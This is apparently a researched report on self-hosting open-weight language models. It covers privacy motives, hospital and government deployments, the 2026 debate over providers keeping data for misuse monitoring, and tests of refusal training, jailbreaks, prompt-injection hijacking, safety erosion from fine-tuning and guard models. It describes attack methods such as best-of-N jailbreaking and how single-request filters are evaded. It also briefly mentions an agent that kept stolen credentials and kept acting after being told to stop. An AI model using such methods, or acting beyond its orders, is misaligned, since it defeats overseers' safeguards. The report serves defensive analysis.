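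Firms often have several of these motives at once. One executive in the Cisco report said the company ran open models in-house because it had "some very sensitive clients", wanted control over its environment, and already ran most of its applications on its own premises. A survey that allowed only one answer would record just one of these reasons.

Firms' stated reasons for self-hosting may also differ from their real ones. Falconer writes that in healthcare, law and finance, sending data to an external API is "often not an option". Privacy law usually does permit it under certain conditions, so the obstacle in many firms may be an internal policy or a cautious data protection officer. A manager who wants to self-host for independence might also win approval more easily by citing privacy. Surveys that ask firms to rank their motives cannot detect this. Asking what they would do if a provider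 met their privacy demands would be more informative.

Even so, privacy is probably one of the main reasons that firms with confidential data self-host. They can get cheap tokens and customisation from an outside host, and if they lose access to one host of an open-weight model, they can often switch to another. But only running the model on their own hardware keeps their data away from every outside host.

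### Missing skills

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software, surveyed 400 IT leaders and professionals involved in hiring and training. Of these, 57% saw a gap in their organisation's ability to handle AI security and risk, 57% saw one in AI operations and monitoring, and 45% saw one in AI infrastructure. In cybersecurity and compliance, 40% said they were understaffed. A firm needs these skills when it takes over a provider's safeguards. However, the survey did not select respondents for self-hosting, and the foundation's education arm and its partner KodeKloud both sell training.

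In an earlier survey specifically about open-source AI, the top challenges in adopting it were data quality, at 44%, and a shortage of technical expertise, at 35% (Linux Foundation, 2025).

SlashData blames immature tools for deploying and updating open models, and doubts that a lack of expertise is holding them back. Among professional developers using closed models, 54% at small businesses and 73% at large enterprises had one in production. Among those using open models, the shares were 53% and 57%. SlashData reasons that if expertise or money were the barrier, large enterprises would do better with open models too.

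Large firms have an advantage in skills, but they also tend to have stricter internal reviews, which could cancel it out. Mozilla notes that closed providers include security audits, terms for US health data and zero data retention with their services. A team using downloaded weights has to assemble its own evidence for the reviewers. Better tools would help with installation and upgrades, but someone would still have to decide who may read the logs and act on an alert.

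Mozilla also compared developers who had given up on open models with those still using them. The two groups complained about cost and compliance at similar rates, but those who had given up were more likely to name operational problems. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at Optiv, a security consultancy, told Forlini that firms bringing AI in-house are "trading control for responsibility".

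### What University Hospital Bonn built

Detailed accounts of self-hosting come mostly from organisations where it worked, because a hospital that abandoned its system or left it accessible to outsiders has little reason to publish the design. The Bonn system is therefore a better guide to what competent self-hosting requires than to what a typical firm does.

The hospital runs its model on one server with eight Nvidia A100 processors in its own data centre. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* describes how the team divided the software into containers, packages that run separately on the same machine, and placed them in three network zones. Requests first reach a proxy, a program that accepts traffic only from the hospital's internal network. The chat page and the model sit in a second zone that has no route to outside networks. An optional third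 zone lets the system contact a few named services at fixed addresses, such as the staff directory that checks logins.

Firewall rules on the server itself block all other outbound traffic. This matters because the team assumed an attacker might already be inside. The hospital cannot easily rule out hidden code in the downloaded files, but it can stop such code from sending patient data out. The team also hardened the proxies against attacks through the chat page, removed privileges the containers did not need, and kept passwords and encryption keys in memory instead of on disk.

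Automated tests check that all this works. They try to reach public internet addresses from inside the containers, compare the firewall rules with the intended ones, check the encryption settings and confirm that the system shuts containers down if a forbidden connection becomes possible. The team can rerun the tests after every update to catch any settings that have changed. The system passed every test. The team designed the tests itself, but the hospital's information security officer also required a live audit.

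Getting approval took work from much of the organisation:

- The board of directors provided funding and approved the system's operation.
- The data protection officer asked for an assessment of the data flows and limited the storage of chats to 30 days.
- The works council, which represents employees, insisted that use be voluntary and that nobody collect usage statistics to monitor staff.
- The compliance department required a course on AI before anyone could log in.

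The works council's condition protects employees from surveillance, but it could also make misuse harder to spot. If the billing clerk worked in Bonn, the condition might rule out counting unusual letters per user. All five threats in the paper's table involve intruders or leaks, and none involves an employee misusing the model with a valid login. Bonn is strong evidence that a hospital can build good security safeguards, but it offers little evidence about safeguards against misuse.

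In July 2025, 22 radiologists, most of them still in training, tried the system for a week with ten ready-made prompts. It ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. The radiologists gave the system a median score of 10 out of 10 for stability and 7 for speed. The monitoring software detected no outside connections. However, the system never handled more than two requests at once, and a week without detected connections is little evidence of how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

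Answer quality varied by task. In six of the ten tasks, including translation and simplifying reports for patients, users reported no critical errors, meaning errors that could harm a patient if left uncorrected. Some of these tasks had few users, and only two people rated translation. When the model drafted conclusions from a radiologist's findings, 3 of 16 users reported at least one critical error. The hospital group's half-page summaries would carry some of the same risk, because the model has to select what to include. No independent experts checked the answers, so the users may have missed errors.

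The team suggests that the same isolation could contain AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and argues that an agent working only with internal databases handles trusted data. That assumption is too optimistic for a hospital that stores letters from other clinics, since a letter could contain a hidden instruction. The outbound filter would stop the agent from sending records to a stranger, but not from changing a record inside the hospital.

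Other hospitals can avoid much of the design work by downloading Bonn's deployment package, which includes settings for smaller models that run on a single consumer-grade processor. They would still need people like the three co-authors from Bonn's research IT department to install and update the package and respond when a test fails.

### The UK trade department's models on Amazon's cloud

The UK's Department for Business and Trade self-hosts on rented machines. Lambert (2025), in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, explains that the department runs open models through Amazon SageMaker, a service for building and running AI models, inside a private network cut off from the public internet. Only authorised users of the department's internal data platform can reach the models. The department also wrote a software package to help its analysts use them.

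Lambert, a data scientist in the department, gives confidentiality as the main reason, since external tools might expose trade negotiations or personal data from businesses. But the planned uses also include analysing parliamentary debates, which are public. The attraction for that work seems to have been access to powerful models, because some teams had previously run open models only on ordinary processors that were too slow for the larger ones.

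By renting from Amazon, the department avoids buying and housing hardware, but the CLOUD Act could still apply because Amazon is a US company. The arrangement keeps the department's prompts away from an AI developer that might store them, but the department still depends on a cloud company.

Lambert reported no critical issues in the first trial, which had 15 users. The post does not include security tests like Bonn's, so it is weaker evidence that the system is safe. Lambert names cost as one of the biggest challenges, because powerful processors are expensive and costs grow with use. The department limits costs by trying to fit larger models onto smaller machines and by sharing machines across teams, though a small law firm would have no other teams to share with.

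## The 2026 dispute over keeping customer data for misuse monitoring

The UK trade department runs its own models partly because external tools might expose what its staff type into them. In June 2026, Anthropic began storing business customers' prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers used to zero data retention, to look for misuse that is visible only across multiple requests. Many customers objected. OpenAI previewed an alternative in August, and Anthropic announced one of its own within two weeks. In both designs, the customer can keep the data while automated systems search it for misuse.

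### Misuse that no single request reveals

A filter that checks one request at a time can catch someone asking for ransomware code, but it is less effective when misuse is spread across requests that each look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Security staff have good reasons to ask both questions, but the two together may point to a planned attack. A monitor can connect them only if it still has the first conversation when the second arrives.

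An attacker can also reword the same prompt slightly, again and again, until a version gets past the filter. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes this method, called best-of-N jailbreaking. If each version independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A filter that checks each prompt separately can't detect the repetition, but a monitor with a record of earlier attempts could block the account after twenty.

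Stolen logins are hard to spot for a similar reason. A thief using a hospital's credentials looks like the hospital to anyone who doesn't know its normal traffic. AI agents add longer and more complicated patterns of activity. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An agent can also cause trouble without a malicious user, for example by continuing to act after being told to stop.

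A provider that discards every request after answering it cannot see any of these patterns. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system has to retain some information to detect behaviour over time.

The monitor might not need the full text, however. Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that label requests as harmful or harmless. A count of blocked requests would be enough to expose the best-of-N attacker. It would not help much with Houze's example, because a classifier would probably have labelled the first question harmless, and the monitor would need the original wording to reassess it later. Gogia therefore sees the two companies' dispute as being about how much raw content a provider needs in addition to such signals.

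### What zero data retention already left out

Zero data retention had exceptions before the 2026 dispute, beyond the flagged images and exchanges that providers keep, because some features cannot work without storage. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which process many requests together, for 29 days, and keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. It warns customers with zero data retention not to rely on the API to block such features. A programmer at the hospital group could therefore upload 4,000 letters as files and leave them on Anthropic's servers, despite the group's zero-retention agreement. OpenAI also stores some data, such as files for fine-tuning, until the customer deletes it.

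### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026 with the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially against cyber and biological misuse. Only approved partners can use Mythos. Under the rule, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days and analyses them together. It has since applied the rule to newer versions, including Fable 5.2.

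The rule changed little for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. It affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that used the models through a cloud company. On Amazon's and Google's own model services, the retained data stays with the cloud company. An organisation buying directly from Anthropic could turn on retention for one workspace and leave it off in the others, so the hospital group could have used Fable 5 to plan staff rotas and an older model to summarise letters.

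By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* referred readers to a technical white paper on the threats and the privacy controls.

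In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule, but considered retention essential for catching attacks that span multiple requests.

Many customers, particularly in regulated industries, had difficulty using the models under this rule, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A firm that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts. TokenKarma adds that some service providers had promised clients that no third party would retain their data. Customers also objected to Anthropic's reviewers. Many firms work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and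 they already have staff with the right training and clearance.

TokenKarma also cites a report by The Verge that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5, and interprets this as a reaction to the retention policy. Microsoft sells access to the same model through Foundry, so if this account is right, the company was wary of terms it was offering its own customers.

These objections can push a firm towards self-hosting, alongside motives such as cost and control, but they do not show that privacy law forbids retention. OpenAI lets hospitals that have signed its US health-data agreement process patient data through eligible services even where OpenAI retains it.

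### Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers. It extends OpenAI's existing checks on single requests to patterns across related ones.

With zero data retention, prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls, where OpenAI's automated system can analyse them. If the system finds a pattern that looks like misuse, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates with its own records and can send OpenAI some of the content to appeal a decision or explain legitimate work.

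In a second version, OpenAI stores the content encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys. The exception for flagged images applies to both versions.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. It had developed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Working with so many customers suggests that development began well before OpenAI's preview, although competition may have affected the timing of the announcement.

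The system analyses a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. The customer can store this traffic in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. When the system detects possible misuse, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. A case contains no prompts or answers, according to Pogorelec, and the team can feed it into the software it already uses to track security alerts.

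Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

The announcement also suspended the 30-day rule for eligible organisations, which could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this arrangement to customers' internal business applications, with possible extensions to products built on Claude. Checks on single requests continue, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, for example in response to misuse. But for these customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up the retained data that it had called essential a few weeks earlier. It may have judged that vetted companies posed less risk, or that losing them would cost too much.

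### Status in December 2026

Anthropic's system entered public beta on 23 November, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. The system is available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and will come to Microsoft Foundry later. The 30-day rule remains the default for the most capable models, but eligible organisations can now use them under the new system.

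Customers under the new system cannot submit new batch jobs, which the hospital group might have wanted for summarizing years of old letters overnight. Customers that use their own encryption key with the most capable models also lose structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed format.

OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a white paper. By late November its developer documentation listed the system as an option for zero-retention customers, who must set up their own storage, and referred to a technical white paper. The documentation also describes two exceptions that give OpenAI more control:

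- OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for a particular customer's use of a model and keep the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages. Its staff do not review these logs unless the law requires it.
- If it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can retain the requests that its classifiers flag and let staff read them.

In both cases, OpenAI promises the customer written notice in advance. This notice is fair to a hospital, but it would also warn a customer planning an attack.

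| | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | Storage the customer controls | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses this option |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer, if it chooses this option |
| What the system analyses | Patterns across related requests | A rolling window of traffic, for signs of serious misuse |
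| Who runs the analysis | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on the model services they operate |
| Who receives the alert | Customer in full; OpenAI in limited form | Customer |
| What the provider learns | Category and severity of the alert | No content reaches its staff; Anthropic's announcement leaves open whether it also sees the alerts |
| Who decides on enforcement | OpenAI decides about the account; the customer investigates and can appeal | The customer decides how to respond; the announcement leaves open when Anthropic would step in |

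### Separating custody from detection

Under the original 30-day rule, when a customer bought directly from Anthropic, Anthropic held the data, ran the detection, reviewed suspicious cases and decided what to do about them. The newer designs divide these jobs. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped shape Anthropic's system, said in the announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* identifies the speaker as Munish Kumar Sharma, the bank's chief information security officer.

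A third party can also take on some of the responsibility for safety. When a hospital uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the data stays within Amazon's environment. Anthropic trains the model, Amazon runs the safeguards and searches the traffic for misuse, and the hospital keeps the records and investigates alerts.

This weakens the argument that a firm must choose between confidentiality and a provider's monitoring, but it also gives the customer new work. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic's promise of "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", but under the older form of zero retention, neither side had to keep the prompts for monitoring. Now the hospital has to store medical letters and the model's answers, decide who may open them, and protect them from intruders. If someone leaves that store open, the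 hospital has a data breach that the older arrangement would have avoided.

The customer-controlled storage also depends on US companies. Anthropic's system currently uses Amazon's or Google's storage services, depending on the deployment, so the CLOUD Act could still apply to a European hospital's letters.

The designs also don't fully settle the provider's role under the GDPR. Barberá warned that a provider may become a controller if it keeps data for its own monitoring. Leaving the data with the customer makes that less likely, but the provider's software still scans the letters, and the provider largely chooses which harms to search for. A hospital would want its contract to specify whether the provider does this monitoring on the hospital's instructions.

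### How far customers can check the monitoring

Customers have to trust that the system catches misuse and that the provider's staff cannot read the data. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that the technical details were not yet public when OpenAI previewed its system. Gogia considers OpenAI's design feasible, since security teams have long worked with derived indicators, but expects verification to be difficult.

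Customer-held keys do not solve this problem, because the monitoring software has to read the text to analyse it. A hospital's own audit log may show when the software opened the store, but it would not show what the software did with the letters afterwards.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who leads work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone. Confidential computing processes data in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. With remote attestation, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running, so a customer can check that the software matches an inspected version. Tetali lists appeals, incident handling and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Each update to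 the monitor could require another inspection.

These techniques could show that the right program is running, but not whether it detects attacks. To find that out, customers need tests in which outsiders imitate patterns like those in Houze's example and count how many the system catches. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent evaluators of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Their work could provide this evidence if it covers Private Safety Processing. Until customers have such results, a hospital has better reason to believe that it controls where its letters are stored than that the monitoring works.

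### When the customer ignores the alert or is the abuser

Anthropic's new system alerts the customer to possible misuse and leaves the customer to review it, though Anthropic acknowledges that human review helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Gogia similarly argues that zero data retention shifts the burden of investigation rather than removing it. A bank's security team can combine an alert with everything else it knows, but a clinic with one IT technician may leave the same alert unread. Many organisations in the Linux Foundation's survey were already short of security staff and might have trouble taking on this work.

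The billing clerk's forty fake invoices might not trigger an alert. Anthropic mentions fraud among the abuses it has seen, but its examples of what the new system searches for are cyber weapons, biological weapons and stolen credentials. A hospital needs to know which harms the provider looks for, and to check for the others itself.

The problem is more serious if the people who receive the alert are the ones misusing the model. A company set up to run scams would ignore a warning about its own scams. A dishonest administrator at a legitimate firm might hide the alert or alter the stored records. Both providers restrict these arrangements to eligible customers, which should keep out some abusers, but a customer's management could change after approval, or an employee could be bribed.

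In principle, OpenAI's design handles this case better, because OpenAI learns the category and severity of each alert and can act without the customer's cooperation. It can also start retaining the customer's flagged content. Anthropic may have similar powers, but in its announcement it emphasizes that alerts go to the customer. For the most serious kinds of misuse, the provider should also receive at least a minimal signal. An honest hospital would lose little privacy, since the signal need not contain any part of a letter.

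If attackers spread their work across accounts stolen from several companies, one company's records might also contain too little to reveal the pattern. Neither provider explains in its announcement whether its system can compare records that different customers hold, and a customer that objects to sharing data with the provider would probably object to that comparison too.

### Self-hosted models

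Neither system monitors a model that the hospital runs itself, because the developer has no traffic to analyse and no account to suspend. If OpenAI withdraws zero data retention from a customer it suspects of misuse, that customer can also download an open-weight model and continue without the monitoring.

This division of work could also apply to self-hosting, though. A hospital could keep its own logs for a limited period and hire a security company to search them for suspicious patterns, in addition to any filters it runs on individual requests. The hospital would keep custody of the data while the security company handled detection, much as Wells Fargo does. It would have to negotiate and pay for this service, whereas Anthropic includes monitoring at no extra charge.

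The security company would also know less about how people misuse the models unless it served many customers. A hospital with a works council agreement like Bonn's might have to renegotiate it before anyone could look for patterns in a single user's requests.

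## Controlled tests of the safeguards an open-weight model carries with it

A self-hosted model comes without a provider's filters and monitoring, but its developer may have built two misuse safeguards into the weights. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, and filtering the training data removes some harmful material before the model learns from it.

### How a developer trains refusals

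Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail the refusal training for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection trained one copy of the model specifically for safety. Another model, with Reflection's safety policy in its instructions, wrote several answers to each request, and a judge model discarded those that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Reflection then trained the safety copy on the remaining answers without showing it the policy, so that it would later follow the policy without having it in its instructions. In a second stage, Reflection rewarded the copy for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Finally, Reflection merged this copy's behaviour with the skills of another copy.

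In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The tests cover sensitive subjects, so Beam would probably refuse a smaller share of a hospital's everyday requests.

Improving one of these numbers tends to worsen the other. During the reward stage, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The merger then reversed part of the first change and most of the second. In early experiments with the same data and method, increasing the safety copy from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut unnecessary refusals by almost half, but also slightly reduced refusals of harmful requests. A clinic that can only afford a small model may get a worse trade-off.

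Reflection also removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text, but it lists filtering aimed at individual harms as future work. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Beam's score suggests that the filtering left much of the relevant knowledge in place, and that Beam therefore relies on refusals to prevent misuse. It doesn't show that Beam could help someone make a weapon.

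Other developers often disclose less. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of open-weight models and found that few developers described their data filtering in any detail. Developers generally did not report testing whether their safeguards would still work after deliberate tampering.

### The same harmful requests, open and hosted

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the comparison closest to a hospital's choice. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers without adding filters. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI tested US models through their providers' services with the usual safeguards on.

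CAISI gave the models 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing software attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

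CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether. The results are a more realistic guide to how easily hospital staff who do not administer the server could misuse the model.

An earlier evaluation found a much wider gap. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarised tests of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four from US developers. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. One of the four US models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the gap may be due as much to how developers trained their models as to who hosted them.

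CAISI's work also has a political side. Its DeepSeek announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". A commentary from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak", which is too sweeping given GLM-5.2's mixed results. The Chinese research institute CAICT has found problems too. It tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT anonymised most of its results, so a hospital choosing a model can learn little from them.

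Some official tests report on a model's safeguards without comparing them with those of other models. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, about another Chinese model. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking during the evaluation. But the agencies wanted to compare the models' hacking ability, so they ran the closed US models with their providers' safeguards turned off.

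Tests on medical requests produced a different ranking. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 risky medical requests about subjects such as overdoses, covert poisoning and dangerous drug combinations. A safe answer would refuse the request, warn the person or redirect them.

| Model | How the testers ran it | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | Hosted service | 0.2% |
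| Llama-3.1-8B | Open weights | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted service | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hosted service, though its weights are open | 7.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | Hosted service | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open weights | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Open weights | 38.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old open-weight model, gave fewer unsafe answers than three of the four hosted models. But every request in the test was risky, so a very cautious model could do well and still be useless to a doctor with an ordinary question about doses. Another AI model, GPT-5, graded the answers, and human experts checked a sample.

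### Hijacking attempts

Researchers call it hijacking when an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in a letter or other outside text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both hosted models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants succeeded at least once against every model.

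Participants could choose their targets, so Dziemian and colleagues later replayed a common set of up to 2,679 successful attacks on all the models and two others. Success rates were higher in the replay because each attack had already worked at least once.

| Model | Weights | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning on | Open | 30% |
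| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |

Open-weight models generally did worse than Claude and GPT models, but two of the closed models did nearly as badly as the worst open one. Buying a hosted service therefore doesn't guarantee protection from hijacking. The large improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro suggests that developers can do a lot to prevent hijacking, but a hospital that runs its own model has to install a new version to benefit.

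The newer Chinese models have improved as well. In 2025, NIST found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. University Hospital Bonn used a DeepSeek model in its trial that summer, but only to write text, not as an agent. In 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on agents in a simulated office with emails, calendars and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US closed ones. The second test covered only one harmful task and one route of attack.

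Small differences in these rates matter if an attacker can keep trying, which is one reason CAISI recommends testing attacks over multiple attempts. If someone sends the hospital group 50 letters with hidden instructions, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. At 4.8%, the contest rate for Kimi K2, it is about 91%. An attacker who knows which open-weight model the hospital uses can also practise on a private copy, with no provider watching. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about being able to study downloaded models offline.

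The contest probably made hijacking easier than it would be at a hospital. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while an attacker writing to a hospital would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they did not study attacks over several turns.

### From test results to real harm

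Tests of whether a model answers harmful requests don't measure how much harm the answers would cause. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. A person would still have to act on the answer, which might take equipment and skills that no model can supply. They might also have found the same information in a library. To measure the harm a model adds, researchers would have to compare people who use it with similar people who don't.

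The tests also can't show how often harmful requests or hidden instructions occur in practice. The 1,100 medical requests were all risky by design, whereas a hospital might see one such request in a month or several in a day. Hospitals that self-host could help by providing records of real attempts, but many would first have to start collecting them.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The tests so far used models as their developers released them, but many firms want a model that writes in their own style. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a leading model on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Others have since found the same effect in several families of open-weight models, according to *SafeTune* (2026), which presents tools for checking and repairing fine-tuned models. One explanation is that refusals depend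 on a small part of the weights' structure, which training on a new task can overwrite.

More recent results are less uniform. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on five harmless datasets, including school maths problems and science questions. They used four settings for each pairing of model and dataset, and tested the fine-tuned models with 1,840 unsafe prompts. On the four datasets where they could check the models' accuracy, safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as before, the smallest model was less safe, and one model that had started with a poor safety score had improved.

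*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same maths problems caused substantial damage, even though the Canadian team also tested one of its two models, Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in training settings or safety tests could explain the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the safety verdict on a fine-tuned model could change with the test questions or the program that judged the answers.

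Medical versions of the same model can differ widely in safety. In the test by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave 1.6% unsafe answers, while three medical versions of it gave 4.8%, 23.9% and, in the case of UltraMedical, 61.2%. Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical's training had consistently improved safety, although it found no significant overall benefit from medical fine-tuning. The two studies may have used different versions of UltraMedical, and they tested different situations. A medical label or a good score in one study is not enough reason for a hospital to trust such a model.

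Several countermeasures exist, including SafeLoRA, which compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training to find the direction in which that training moved them. If a later fine-tuning update differs too much from this direction, SafeLoRA adjusts the update to fit it. During fine-tuning, RefusalGuard instead protects the structures involved in refusal. In its own tests, it preserved safety much better than ordinary fine-tuning and remained competitive at maths.

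The hospital that trained a model on its physicians' letters could test it with the same harmful requests before and after training. It should use more than one set of requests and have someone read a sample of the answers. This takes little work compared with preparing the letters, and it would reveal damage as large as Li and colleagues found.

### Guard models and false alarms

A self-hosting firm can replace some of the provider's filtering with a guard model. Li and colleagues tested four guard models on their medical requests. The guards prevented some unsafe answers, but their blocking was brittle and they often failed to direct people to safe help. Jaiswal and colleagues tested five lightweight defences, including input filters, on small open-weight models. The defences stopped simple attacks, but longer and more elaborate prompts consistently got past them.

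Guard models also raise false alarms. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, some of the models answered everything with a single letter. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, probably because they were unlike anything in its training data. Guard models might also wrongly flag hospital letters that mention overdoses, assaults or controlled drugs.

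Even a guard model with low error rates will mostly raise false alarms if harmful prompts are rare. Take a service that handles 100,000 prompts a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a guard model that catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- Of the 10 harmful prompts, it catches 9 or 10 (9.5 on average).
- Of the 99,990 harmless prompts, it flags about 1,000.
- Fewer than one alert in 100 is therefore real.

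Someone has to read these alerts. At two minutes each, that would take about 34 hours a day, which is more than four full-time staff could cover. If the smaller hospital group's 2,000 staff each sent five prompts a day, with harmful prompts equally rare, it would get about 100 false alarms and one real one daily. Reading them would take over three hours, and the reader would need permission to see patients' letters.

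The hospital could block flagged prompts automatically so that nobody has to read them, but 100 legitimate requests a day would then fail, some of them perhaps urgent. It could also run a second, slower check on flagged prompts only. If this check kept 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 9 real alerts and 50 false ones would remain in the larger example, and one person could read them in two hours. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two guard models trained on similar data would probably misclassify many of the same letters.

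A hospital should measure a guard model's false-alarm rate on its own letters before switching the model on, because the hospital cannot work out from a published catch rate how many people it will need to handle the alerts.

### What developers can do before release

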